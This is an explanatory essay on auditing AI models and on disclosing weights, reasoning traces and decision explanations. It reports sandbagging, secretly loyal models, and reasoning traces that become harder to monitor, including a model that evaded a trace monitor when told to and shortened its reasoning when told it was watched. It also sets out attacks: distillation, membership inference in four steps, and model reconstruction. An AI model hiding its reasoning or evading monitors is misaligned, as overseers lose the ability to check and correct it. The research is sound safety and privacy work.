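For some systems, black-box access may be nearly all an auditor needs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 copies, each with one flaw. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

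GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, audited every copy three times using only the predictions and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the copy with the smallest reversal. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these flaws found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to pass, while 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. In 21 of 24 runs on flawless models, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem. A hospital would need someone to sort through these lists, although when GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw, it nearly always put it at the top.

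Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks and asked it to write formulas that reproduced the networks' predictions. The weights barely improved the formulas, which scored 0.951 with them and 0.947 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Liu and Yang didn't test whether weights would help it find flaws, but it had already succeeded in 69 of 72 attempts without them, so there was little room for improvement.

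Stroke models are unusually easy to query. They take 25 inputs and return one number, so an auditor can change one input at a time and see how the output changes. The prompt also listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text, and its auditor may not know what to look for.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to be secretly loyal to a particular party. Auditors who didn't know which party failed to detect the loyalty, whether they used fixed techniques or an automated auditor that held whole conversations. Auditors who knew the party could bring out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 70 per cent of conversations. But one model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations even without the loyalty training, so such answers alone were weak evidence of a hidden loyalty.

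*AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with deliberate tampering of this kind, recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. The loyalty experiment only partly supports that advice, because it shows that black-box audits failed but not that white-box audits would have succeeded.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

All these experiments share a weakness in that they used planted faults. These may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually add them through brief extra training on a narrow topic, which can leave an obvious trace in the activations. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models that had harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk with up to seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, in most cases, models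 with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool detected the quirk would then come mostly from the training method.

The differences were large. Mixing the quirk into a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, often made it harder to detect. Distillation, in which a new model learns the quirk from another model's outputs, had a stronger effect, and the tools generally found far less. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable evidence that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. Their models had only about a billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, a tool's success on one kind of planted fault is weak evidence that it will work on others.

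Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team tried to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, whereas a fault that arises by accident in training isn't designed to fool anyone. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbagged on its own might plan it in a written reasoning trace that an auditor could read. But such a model might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which their models could not.

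Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched a language model's replies to real users for unexpected behaviour instead of planting faults. They then changed one detail of the prompt at a time to find the cause. One model, for example, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigators renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, which indicated that the original names had caused it.

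Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments as questions with known answers. They showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some trials, Claude could also use one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 questions about one model, they changed Claude's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, where guessing scores 0.5. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

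The tools usually detected both the relevant detail of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly gave the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. This helps explain why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a topic that nobody has mentioned, so the auditor only has to notice that it is out of place. In natural behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, among many other details.

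Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which auditors can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. For each case, both models guessed the cause within three attempts at least 60 per cent of the time.

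The study covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt, and anyone able to do that doesn't need a white-box tool. The tools might still be useful where no such experiment is possible, for instance in working out whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, but auditors would then be relying on answers that nobody could check.

### More information, more faults found, more faults corrected

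These three results are different, though advocates of white-box access often treat them as one. A tool can give an auditor more information without helping them find any more faults, as the sparse autoencoder did with the cheating programmer. Karvonen and colleagues measured whether information from activations helps someone predict a model's behaviour, and Liu and Yang measured whether weights help someone describe a model, but neither group counted faults.

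The auditing games measured how many faults overseers found, but that number means little without the number of false accusations. A developer that receives ten warnings, nine of them wrong, may stop investigating. Of the language-model games, only Taylor and colleagues' included harmless models, which made it possible to measure false accusations. The blue team, which did the auditing, could have caught both sandbaggers (models that deliberately underperform) by accusing all five models. False accusations lowered the team's score more than missed sandbaggers did.

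Correction has been tested the least. The closest result also comes from the sandbagging game, where training on one correct answer to a task removed the underperformance on that task from both sandbagging models, even though the blue team couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers apply this training even without proof of sandbagging. They caution that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises naturally. Training on a different task failed against Oak's narrower sandbagging, so an auditor has to know which ability to test.

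Even this only corrects the test result, and a developer that discovers its model can carry out cyberattacks still has to add safeguards or withhold the model. None of these experiments gave one group of developers a white-box diagnosis and another a black-box report of the same fault, then compared their repairs. Casper and colleagues' claim that looking inside leads to better repairs is therefore plausible but untested. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

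### Which internals are worth demanding

The evidence is strongest for giving overseers the ability to retrain a model. Retraining exposed Cedar after prompts had failed, and it would probably have exposed Oak. Overseers can retrain a model with de facto white-box access and don't need a copy of the weights.

Giving overseers more control over prompts deserves a higher priority than it usually gets. The best tools in AuditBench worked without access to the model's weights, but they required control over the prompt's format and the opening words of the reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. For a small clinical model, unlimited queries and a program to check the results may be enough for a first audit.

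Activations can give an auditor useful leads. The auditor also needs a trusted model and a broad range of ordinary conversations for comparison, because without them a probe may flag a double negative as a lie. An alarm from a probe should prompt further tests, but on present evidence it isn't enough to decide whether a model is safe.

The case for giving overseers access to training data rests more on reasoning than on experiment, because none of these experiments measured the effect of that access separately. Training data is still the easiest place to see which groups of patients a hospital model was never trained on.

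This evidence gives the least support to demands for a full copy of the weights, since an auditor can retrain a model or read its activations without one. None of these experiments tested gradient-based search, which is the main gap in the evidence. If it works as well at finding failures in language models as it does in image classifiers, auditors will have a stronger reason to ask for white-box access, though de facto access would be enough for this search too.

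## Should a model's weights, inner mechanisms and written reasoning be public?

Auditors can do most of their work without taking a copy of the model. But somebody has to choose the auditors, and everyone else must rely on what they report. Publishing a model's internals lets anyone check them, including critics the developer would never have invited, but it also makes them available to attackers and competitors. The balance of benefits and risks is different for weights, accounts of inner mechanisms and reasoning traces.

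### Weights

Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. The developer usually keeps the training data and code private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but can't reproduce it from scratch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits of such releases against their risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the question.

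Outsiders who have a model's weights can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, look for biases and bugs, and test its defences with the tools attackers would use. Some research on models' inner workings is impossible without the weights. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building.

Open weights make faults easier to find but harder to remove from every copy in use. Outsiders who find a fault can retrain their own copy without waiting for the developer, but the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, unlike a repair on the developer's own servers. If many products rely on the same few open models, they all inherit any flaw that remains.

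Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A developer can release a closed model later but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Nor can it see how people use those weights or cut off those who misuse them. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is the main safeguard that stays with the weights, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Users can even weaken it by accident when they train the model on harmless data. Once a skilled team has removed the safeguards, it can share the altered model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

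Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They would set the threshold by comparing the risk with society's capacity to withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable only where defences are strong. But published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared. They also give no formula for the comparison and recommend a "holistic judgment", which gives a company that wants to publish wide discretion.

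Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one defence that survives release fairly well. Models trained this way resist later tampering far better than models patched after training, because removing a safeguard can't restore material the model was never trained on. But a user can supply that material in a prompt or through a search tool.

For models of intermediate risk, Tse and colleagues recommend opening access in stages. Their example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, released in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got access through the company's servers, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find faults while it can still correct them for everyone. Publishing the weights at the last stage is just as irreversible as releasing them immediately, so staging is only useful if the developer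 is willing to stop before that point.

### How much a release adds

How far open models trail closed ones also matters, because releasing another set of weights adds little risk if people can already get the same help easily elsewhere. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and outside audits for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for one that is well behind.

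They describe open models' abilities as increasingly close to those of the best models. They give no figure for the gap, although they cite a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute of how far open models trail on cyber tasks. They acknowledge that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what is already available. A developer that claims its release adds little risk should therefore have to show that comparison.

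An attacker may get less from a closed, monitored model than from an equally capable open one, so the two should be compared by what attackers can actually obtain from each. Comparisons can also mislead when each developer compares its model only with the previous release, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this weakness in the argument that another group will soon publish anyway.

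The case for publishing weights is strong for models well behind the frontier, since outsiders gain a great deal and attackers gain little. At the frontier, a developer should need better evidence to publish weights than to show them to an auditor, because if something goes wrong it can end the auditor's access but cannot recall published weights.

### Inner mechanisms

Researchers can also publish how a model works without publishing its weights. They might describe which activations accompany a refusal or how a monitor recognises a dangerous request. Barez and colleagues illustrate the benefits with an imaginary medical chatbot. A patient reports passing out at home for a few seconds, and the chatbot recommends going to hospital. When the patient replies that it was probably just stress, the chatbot agrees.

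To correct this, researchers could write pairs of replies, one that keeps to the original advice and one that gives way. They would record the model's activations for each reply and calculate the average difference between the two kinds. Adding that difference to the activations in later conversations should make the model less likely to give way. If the researchers publish the method, other developers can use it and find out where it fails. Their testing matters because such corrections often work less well on conversations unlike the ones used to create them.

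Publication can also help attackers, since someone who understands how a safeguard works may find it easier to defeat.

Barez and colleagues accept this risk but don't think it justifies restricting the research. They advise developers to combine safeguards that work in different ways, and to test the system against adversaries who fully understand them. Researchers who discover how a deployed model fails should work with its developer to fix the failure before publishing. They should also weigh the harm of publishing sensitive details, and sometimes leave them out.

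Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an AI safeguard should still work when attackers know everything about it except its secret settings. This is hard to achieve because monitors that read activations can already become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Still, a safeguard that depends on nobody learning how the monitor works could fail after one leak. A developer can publish its general method and keep only the current monitor's exact settings private.

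Open research also exposes mistaken explanations. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small neural networks had learned a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then showed that both accounts were incomplete and found a broader explanation that covered them. If a company had kept the first account private, it might have based a safety decision on that account.

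Publication may also affect AI models, because developers train them on large amounts of published text. Barez and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable models could learn to represent information in ways that resist known methods of analysis. There may already be an example in written reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites a paper titled *Training on documents about monitoring leads to CoT obfuscation* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace). Developers could leave such papers out of the training data, and people could still read them.

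### Why developers hide reasoning traces

An AI agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, may write down a plan before acting. An overseer who reads the trace might notice a plan to cheat on a test or exceed the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring traces as one layer of safety, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code that agents write.

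OpenAI calls a model "monitorable" if a monitor can predict important facts about its behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models tend to be more monitorable when they reason for longer. A small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also makes it easier to monitor.

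Users also value traces because they can follow a solution and check it. Yet companies that sell access to their models often show only a short summary of the trace, or nothing. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, explain that a competitor can distil such a model by training its own on the traces. A few tens of thousands of traces can be enough for the new model to reason comparably well. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, add that traces may contain hidden instructions, safety policies or private information.

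In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
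| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are one company's claims about its competitors, and the announcement doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

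Even if every figure is right, hiding reasoning traces addresses only part of the problem. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, but it mentions no such attempt by MiniMax, which accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. Zhang and colleagues, among other later researchers, question how much hiding traces protects a model's abilities.

Anthropic makes both a commercial and a security argument against distillation. The security argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could spread dangerous abilities. This is a reason to stop anyone from copying a model in bulk, whereas losing an advantage over competitors matters mainly to Anthropic and its investors.

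### Traces that inform readers but teach rivals less

Some researchers have looked for a compromise between publishing full traces and publishing summaries. Ding and colleagues edit each trace by removing remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moving intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that support them.

The first edit takes advantage of how distillation works. The new model, or "student", learns to predict each word of the original model's trace, and its error on a word is

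error = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the correct word. A word that the student thought 90 per cent likely has an error of 0.11, while one that it thought 10 per cent likely has an error of 2.30. The badly predicted words change the student most, and many of them are remarks like "Wait", which tell a human reader little. Removing these remarks therefore disrupts the training without losing much information.

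The second edit relies on the fact that people can easily follow a proof when they already know its conclusion, while a student model usually has to work through the steps to reach it. Examples that give the conclusion first therefore teach the model less.

Ding and colleagues trained student models of several sizes on both versions of the same traces and tested them on mathematics, coding and science. The sizes below are in billions of weights.

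| Size of student | Average score with original traces | Average score with edited traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.40 | 25.89 |
| 14 billion | 60.80 | 49.76 |
| 32 billion | 69.76 | 63.65 |

On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the largest student model scored 46.88 when trained on the edited reasoning traces, down from 54.17 with the originals. The edits make copying less effective but don't prevent it. The largest student still outscored the 14-billion-weight student trained on the originals, so a rival could make up for the loss by training a bigger model.

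In a survey, 31 people made 124 comparisons between versions of the traces. Most thought the edited traces were about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred the edited ones to summaries. But nobody tested whether an overseer could still detect misbehaviour from the edited traces.

That gap matters more for the method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026), which deletes whole sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the reasoning. It first removes those that express doubt, then those that set out a plan, then those in which the model checks its own work. Student models trained on the shortened traces did worse, but the original model's answers stayed the same because the editing happened after it had finished.

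Readers also lose more as more sentences are deleted. On one set of mathematics problems, an AI judge gave the original traces 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. Removing up to five sentences lowered the score to 4.34, and removing up to 30 lowered it to 2.56. On easier problems with a similar starting score, it fell to 1.06. Hartman and colleagues also cite evaluations in which how well such defences worked varied with the task and with the copier's budget and access.

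An overseer most needs to read a model's doubts, plans and self-checks. If a model wrote that it would underperform on a test, this method might delete that sentence as a plan. Hartman and colleagues also want the deletions to be hard to detect, so that copiers can't filter out the altered traces. An overseer who wasn't told about the deletions could mistake an edited trace for an unedited one. These methods are therefore unsafe for an audit, though they may suit a student following a proof.

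### Does being read change what a model writes?

Another argument for keeping reasoning traces secret is that publishing them could lead the developer to reward traces that look acceptable. Overseers read traces because they expect a model to write down reasoning that its final answer leaves out, and a model trained this way may stop doing so.

Suppose a coding model cheats on a task and writes its plan to do so in its reasoning trace. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader reads the trace and penalises the plan, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. In the second case, the model still cheats, but the trace no longer contains the evidence.

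Showing a trace to a user doesn't alter the model in this way. Pressure arises if the developer trains on ratings from users who have read the traces, or trains the model to write traces that won't embarrass the company. The argument therefore applies most directly to grading traces, and to publishing them only when that influences training.

OpenAI accidentally gave automated graders access to reasoning traces during part of the training of several recent models. It investigated and argued that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Limited accidental exposure may therefore do little harm, but this doesn't show that penalising suspicious traces deliberately and for longer would be safe.

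OpenAI's earlier work also suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning, at the scale of current leading models, does not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average. But on certain tasks that needed little reasoning, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

Keeping graders from seeing reasoning traces may not be enough to keep the traces informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites another paper, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, whose title suggests that rewarding final answers can also make the reasoning less revealing.

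The style of a model's written reasoning may also affect how easily it can be monitored. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. The models became harder to monitor, although nobody had trained them to evade a monitor or told them to hide anything. Instructions to hide their reasoning made them even harder to monitor. They remained easier to monitor when the misbehaviour required a lot of reasoning, and when they worked on longer tasks as agents.

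This is the best evidence here for worrying about published traces, because a company that expects customers to read the traces has a reason to adjust their style. The experiment used specially altered models, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary change of tone would matter. Prompts asking for transparency restored some of the lost monitorability in several settings.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces, and called this reassuring. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. According to the trade publication Forkast, Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of how well a model can control its traces, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When evaluators told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its traces caught less than 11 per cent of the misbehaviour.

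OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

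*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes a passage from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, reporting that monitorability also fell in standard tests, not only in those that encouraged evasion. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes an evaluation in which merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. This matters for disclosure because Astra's written reasoning could change when it was told that someone would read it.

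The cause of the overall decline is disputed. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which the model does part of its reasoning without expressing it in words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that this alarmed safety researchers, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected that the company had limited the technique's use. OpenAI attributes the decline mostly or entirely to other causes, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* expresses doubt about this.

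These accounts show that a safeguard OpenAI found reassuring in March had become much less dependable by September, but none shows that grading or publishing traces made Astra harder to monitor. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now".

Developers may be able to train models to write more revealing traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes a way to do this without giving the model feedback from a monitor, so that it doesn't learn which monitor to evade. The paper acknowledges that this can't guarantee success, since a model might learn to write traces that look easy to monitor while still being able to conceal its reasoning. Low scores for a model's control over its traces can also mislead, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* warns against putting too much confidence in them.

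Developers can publish measurements of monitorability without publishing the reasoning traces themselves, which rivals could copy. OpenAI has released test data and code for such measurements and added results for several older models to their system cards, though some of its tests use private or restricted data. Tse and colleagues also want system cards to state whether a model uses extended internal reasoning, whether a monitor reads all of it or only the final output, and what risks the monitoring misses.

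### What hiding traces from users justifies

The risk of distillation is a good reason for developers not to send full traces to millions of accounts whose owners they can't identify. It is a much weaker reason to refuse an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, who can examine traces from chosen tests without taking the tens of thousands that distillation requires. A developer worried about leaks can stop the auditor from copying the traces.

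A developer may be justified in removing passages that contain private information from a reasoning trace. The developer should mark and explain each removal, because otherwise an auditor can't tell removed reasoning from reasoning that never took place. A summary is not an adequate replacement for the trace, because the person or model that writes it selects which doubts and plans to leave out.

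Models may learn to write acceptable traces if their traces are graded, which is a reason for developers to keep traces out of grading. Auditors can still read them, because reading a trace doesn't train the model. The risk arises if the developer responds to an auditor's complaint by training the model until the suspicious sentences disappear. The developer should instead correct the behaviour, then check the result with tests that weren't used in the training.

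Auditors also need to know whether graders read the reasoning traces during training, whether anyone trained the model to write in a particular style, and how much of its reasoning never appears as text. Without those facts, an auditor can't tell whether a harmless-looking trace comes from a harmless model or from one that has learned to leave things out.

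## What can an explanation of a single decision give away?

Someone whose bank turns down a loan application wants to know the reason and whether they can do anything about it, and has little use for the model's weights. The bank can answer with a short explanation of that one decision, and in some cases the law requires it to. Researchers have found ways to work backwards from such explanations to the training data, the applicant's private details or the model itself, even though releasing an explanation looks far safer than publishing the model's internals. This is possible because software calculates the explanation from those internals.

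### Four forms of explanation

Feature scores show how strongly each piece of information pushed the decision one way or the other. A loan officer who sees a large score for the applicant's postcode may suspect that the model uses it as a stand-in for race. The simplest feature scores are gradients, one for each input. LIME, a popular alternative, makes many altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP averages how much each piece of information changes the output when it is added to various combinations of the others. The size of the scores can hint at whether the applicant's record was in the training data, and a leaked set of scores can reveal what the applicant wrote on the form.

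A counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have succeeded, for example one with £2,000 less debt. The applicant can act on it, and an overseer can use it to spot a decision that depended on something trivial. An attacker can also use it to estimate where the boundary between approval and refusal lies.

A bank could instead show the applicant similar cases from the training data, such as three past borrowers who defaulted. An overseer can then judge whether the comparison is fair. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 57 studies, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note that ordinary users understand examples easily but find feature scores difficult. However, real examples expose other people's records even without an attack. Some methods avoid disclosing a record directly by generating artificial examples.

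The last form is a simpler substitute model, such as a small decision tree that imitates a complicated network. An overseer can read all its rules, including those that no single explanation would show. But the tree only approximates the original, so it may leave out the rule that causes a fault. A substitute can also expose the training data, and *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, cites experiments in which one did so more than the original model. Once a company has published a substitute, the company can't limit how often people query it.

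### How an attacker identifies someone in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If every patient in the training data had cancer, learning that someone was in it reveals their diagnosis. A common version of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the training data and trains imitation models, called shadow models, on some of them.
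2. The attacker asks the shadow models about all the records, knowing which ones each model trained on.
3. The attacker trains another program to distinguish the answers about members (records used in training) from the answers about non-members.
4. The attacker submits the target's record to the real model and runs that program on the answer.

This can work because models are often more confident about records they trained on. Explanations can reveal that confidence even if the service returns only "yes" or "no". Suppose a model calculates the probability *p* that an applicant will repay from a weighted sum of the applicant's details, using the standard logistic formula. The gradient is then

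gradient = *p*(1 − *p*) × **w**

where **w** is the list of weights. If the model is 99 per cent confident about a member, each score is 0.0099 times its weight. If it is 70 per cent confident about a similar non-member, each score is 0.21 times its weight, about 21 times as large. The spread between the scores grows in the same proportion. An attacker can therefore treat small, tightly grouped scores as a sign of membership.

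In this simple model, the gradient's size adds no information if the bank already publishes *p*. Larger networks respond differently to different inputs, so their explanations may contain extra information. Oksuz and colleagues complain that many studies don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a better attack. They cite a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues that used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter. The attack did well, but a version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin.

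Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, for a similar reason. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records the model has seen, so an application that was in the training data may need a larger change before the decision flips. An attacker can measure that change directly from the counterfactual.

### What the recent experiments found

Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, turned this idea into an attack that needs only one query for each target. LIME's simple formula defines an approximate boundary near the applicant's record. If the formula is **w**·**x** + *b* and the cut-off for approval is *c*, the distance from the record **x** to that boundary is

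distance = |**w**·**x** + *b* − *c*| / ‖**w**‖

where ‖**w**‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow. The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 records whose membership they already know, to find the distance that best separates members from non-members. Hamdache and colleagues tested LIME and several kinds of counterfactual on four sets of tabular data and two sets of images, and report success rates of up to 0.95. That is the best case, and few attackers will have a reliable list of members to start from. Still, the result weakens an earlier reassurance. In 2021 Shokri, Strobel and Zick had found no useful sign of membership in LIME's explanations.

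*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) compared shadow-model attacks with and without counterfactuals. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent on a model that used brain signals to detect whether a person's eyes were open. They also usually improved the attack on a model that located people indoors from Wi-Fi signals. But accuracy is a poor guide to the danger for any one person, because it doesn't show how often the attack wrongly identifies a non-member as a member.

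In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) used a more informative measure. They counted how many members their attack caught when it was allowed to flag only 0.1 per cent of non-members. Random guessing would catch 0.1 per cent of members. They tested 15 explanation methods on two collections of everyday images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one of traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the attack caught about 10 per cent of members from LIME's scores and 45 per cent from Anchors, a method that lists the features that are enough to determine a decision. It caught fewer than 1 per cent from Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that mattered most.

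These figures are for a strong attacker. The shadow model was trained on images that were also in the real training data, and Ben Hmida and colleagues reported the best of 20 runs. When they gave the attacker separate images, the share of members caught using LIME fell from 10.26 to 4.6 per cent, although the share rose slightly for some other methods. They had also trained the attack on non-members from a different source than the members, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. When both came from the same source, as is standard, the attack caught between 0.07 and 0.52 per cent of members.

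The survey by Oksuz and colleagues helps show which leaks are well established. Several studies have found that gradients carry signs of whether a record was in the training data, though the amount varies with the data and with how closely the model has fitted its training records. The evidence on counterfactuals is more mixed. In one study, an attack on credit records correctly identified 5.13 per cent of the records used in training while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others, but some of the study's attacks on income and diabetes records did little better than chance. Most of the research covers tables and images, so it provides little evidence about the explanations that language models give in words.

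### Exposing the person who asked

An explanation can also reveal private facts about someone who was never in the training data. If a bank scores applicants with a weighted sum of independent inputs, the SHAP score for income is the weight on income multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. Suppose the weight is 0.002 per pound, the average is £30,000 and the score is −16. Anyone who sees the score and knows the weight and the average can calculate that the applicant earns £22,000.

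Real models are rarely this simple, but Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) that worked on more complicated ones, including models on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. The attacker submitted made-up records to learn how inputs affect SHAP scores, then used that knowledge to estimate another customer's inputs from their scores. The attacker needs that customer's explanation, which might come from a leaked file or a post asking for advice. An organisation should therefore protect stored explanations as carefully as the forms people filled in.

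Leaving a sensitive fact out of a model's inputs may not keep it private. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred people's race and sex from feature scores even when neither was an input, because other inputs were correlated with them. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested three defences against this attack: artificial training data, noise added during training and noise added to the explanations. The best result cut the risk by 49 per cent without harming the model or its explanations.

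### Rebuilding the model

Explanations can also give away the model. Suppose a bank calculates its score as

score = **w**·**x** = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

For each input, the gradient gives the change in the score when that input alone rises by one unit, which is the weight on that input. So a single gradient explanation reveals every weight. Someone who saw only scores would need about as many queries as there are weights, because each answer contains one number.

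*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to a small neural network. The network has *h* hidden units, each of which is either off or adds a weighted sum of the inputs to the result. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like one weighted sum and its gradient stays the same.

The attacker checks the gradient at points along a straight line through the possible inputs. If the gradient differs between two points, at least one unit has switched between them. The attacker keeps halving the gap until it almost certainly contains a single switch, then subtracts one gradient from the other. The difference gives that unit's weights, but not whether they add to the result or subtract from it. After finding all *h* units this way, the attacker determines these signs with a few more queries per unit.

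With gradients, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, *d*. Without gradients, it grows at least in proportion to *d* × *h*. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units would take several hundred queries instead of 100,000. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs.

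Milli and colleagues also trained copies of larger networks to match the gradients they received. According to the survey, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit. Harder tasks still require many queries, even with gradients. In a later attack on CIFAR-10, gradients cut the number of queries needed for 81 per cent accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

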